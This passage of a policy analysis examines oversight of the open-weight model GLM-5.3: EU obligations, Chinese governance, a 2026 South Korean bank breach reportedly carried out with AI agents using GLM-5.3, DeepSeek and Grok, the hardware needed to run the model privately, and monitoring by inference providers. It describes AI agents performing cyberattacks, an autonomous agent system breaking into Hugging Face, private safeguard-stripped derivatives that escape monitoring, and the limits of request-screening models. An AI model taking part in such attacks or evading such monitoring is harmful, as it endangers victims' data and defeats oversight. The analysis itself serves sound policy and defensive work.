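Z.AI probably can't claim the lighter duties for open-source models for GLM-5.3, because its security review requires some companies to get further permission. Moonshot's separate agreement for large sellers of Kimi K3 does the same. Flash is more likely to qualify for the lighter duties because it has an MIT licence.

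The duties to assess risks and report serious incidents apply only if GLM-5.3 has systemic risk. Its model card doesn't give enough information to tell whether its training exceeded 10²⁵ operations. GLM-5.3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, so multiplying all 753 billion weights by the amount of training text would greatly overestimate the number of operations. The Commission could demand the figure, or designate the model as having systemic risk because of its abilities.

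Z.AI could object that the law is meant for models that match the most advanced ones, and that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind them in hacking. I think the Commission would have the better argument, because an attacker doesn't need the best model available, and a model that can build exploits without human help can cause widespread damage.

None of this guarantees that Z.AI will cooperate. Several large Chinese developers seem to have ignored the duty to publish a training-data summary, and a fine would put pressure on Z.AI only if it wanted to keep doing business in Europe.

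### China's influence over the next release

China has more power over Z.AI than any other government, but it can't recall the copies already abroad either.

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. According to Z.AI and Concordia AI, the committee recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, tell users about a model's risks and their own security responsibilities, and specify forbidden uses. Developers who followed this advice would tell careful users what to avoid, and might give a hosting platform a clearer reason to remove a derivative. GLM-5.3's licence doesn't list forbidden uses.

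China's cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", but officials have reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. To work, such a restriction would also have to keep the weights off public sites inside China, because a single person there could copy them to a server abroad.

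If Beijing had required Z.AI to offer GLM-5.3 only as a hosted service, Z.AI could have watched how people used the model, blocked attackers and corrected the model for everyone. The American and Japanese agencies would have lost some of their independence, because Z.AI could have monitored and changed the service they were testing. Foreign companies would have had to send their data to Z.AI or to a partner it had approved. Oversight would have improved mainly for Z.AI and the Chinese government.

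### How the South Korean breaches came to light

On 30 September news broke that hackers had breached several South Korean financial institutions. The first reports named at least seven, including Hana Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Shinhan Bank, and put the number of people affected at 68,000 or more. The stolen data included names, phone numbers, incomes and borrowing histories. On 6 October President Lee Jae Myung said there were signs that the attackers had used AI agents (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). By 14 October the official count had reached 16 firms and about 100,000 records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*).

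On 7 October, the American security company CrowdStrike published a report on the attacks. The company said the attacker was active between late September and early October and probably spoke Chinese (The Korea Times, *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks*, 2026). The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese program that automatically probes computer systems for weaknesses. American lawmakers later said ARTEX ran on a DeepSeek model. According to CrowdStrike, the attacker also used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which people can connect to other companies' models (Lee, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, 2026).

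Someone used GLM-5.3 in a serious attack about a month after Z.AI published its weights, and the public learned of it only after the attacker had stolen the data. It isn't known how much GLM-5.3 contributed. The attacker had several models available and might well have succeeded without it. The attacker also used Grok, a hosted model, which shows that an operator who can monitor its customers may still fail to stop them in time.

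If the attacker used GLM-5.3 through a company's service, that company handled the requests and could have seen the sessions earlier and closed the account. If the attacker ran a private copy, no company was in a position to do this, and investigators had to work backwards from the damage. They found 33 internet addresses connected with the attacks, but an address identifies a machine on a network, not the model running on it.

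South Korea's Financial Services Commission responded by reviewing 555 financial firms by 8 October, and found security deficiencies at 130 of them. It wants to hold chief executives and boards more accountable, and the authorities are considering loosening the rules that separate banks' internal networks from the internet, so that banks can use more AI in their defences. These measures could help against any attacker, including one whose model nobody can identify. They are probably more useful than another attempt to take GLM-5.3 off public sites, though connecting banks' internal systems to outside AI services also creates risks.

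### Running GLM-5.3 in private

GLM-5.3's size offers some protection, because most people don't own a computer that can run it. The memory needed for the weights alone is approximately

gigabytes ≈ billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

The table gives the result for three levels of precision, with the smallest number of 80-gigabyte data-centre processors that could hold the weights.

| Bits per weight | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
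|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,506 GB, 19 processors | 643 GB, 9 processors |
| 8 | 753 GB, 10 processors | 321 GB, 5 processors |
| 4 | 377 GB, 5 processors | 161 GB, 3 processors |

A working system needs additional memory for the text it is processing. Even so, a small company or an organised criminal group could afford ten processors. If each cost $3 an hour to rent, ten would cost $720 a day. Compression makes private use cheaper still. By 2 September people had made several 4-bit versions, including one for Apple computers, and Apple has sold a desktop machine with enough memory to hold that version. It would answer slowly, and a compressed model may be less capable than the original, but outsiders would not see what it was doing.

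A team that makes a version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards can share it privately instead of posting it on a site like Hugging Face, so it would never appear in a list of derivatives. Someone could do the same with a version fine-tuned on stolen bank documents or their own collection of exploits. An agency that had tested every public derivative would know nothing about these private versions.

Much private use is legitimate. In July 2026, an autonomous system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide to running open models for defence, reports that staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but failed. Such analysis involves giving a model large amounts of real attack data, which a hosted model's safeguards can easily mistake for an attempted attack. Defenders can avoid this problem by running a model privately. A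 ban on running GLM-5.3 privately would therefore take a useful tool from law-abiding defenders, while criminals could ignore it.

### What cloud and inference providers can do

People who don't have the hardware must rent it or use a model that someone else runs. Z.AI and Concordia AI expect hosting platforms and the companies that deploy models to take over customer identity checks and usage monitoring. They consider these platforms and companies the main remaining points of control.

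Cloud providers normally don't inspect what customers run on their machines. An order for ten processors for a day is ordinary and could come from a university or a hospital. Inspecting every rented machine would expose confidential work, and many businesses would refuse it. Identity checks are less intrusive. They wouldn't reveal that a customer was running GLM-5.3, but after an attack they could help the police identify who had rented the computers. A criminal might use stolen documents or another person's account, so the checks may discourage misuse but can't reliably prevent it.

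An inference provider can do much more. It can look for signs of an attack in its traffic, refuse to continue and close accounts. It can also add a separate model that screens requests and responses, or replace GLM-5.3 with a corrected version for all its customers. A regulator could require these measures and then test whether they work. Attackers are hard to tell from defenders, since both ask for help finding flaws. A provider could give verified security teams wider access and keep stricter limits for everyone else, which would at least avoid the problem Hugging Face had in July.

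Such rules would most affect people who lack the money, equipment or patience to run the model themselves. They may make up a large share of would-be attackers, and President Lee worried that AI lets people without specialised skills hack easily. A determined attacker could switch to a provider in a country without the rules. Governments could reduce the number of such countries by agreeing on common requirements. China would have to take part, because many of the companies that could offer GLM-5.3 are Chinese, as are the Ascend processors that can run it.
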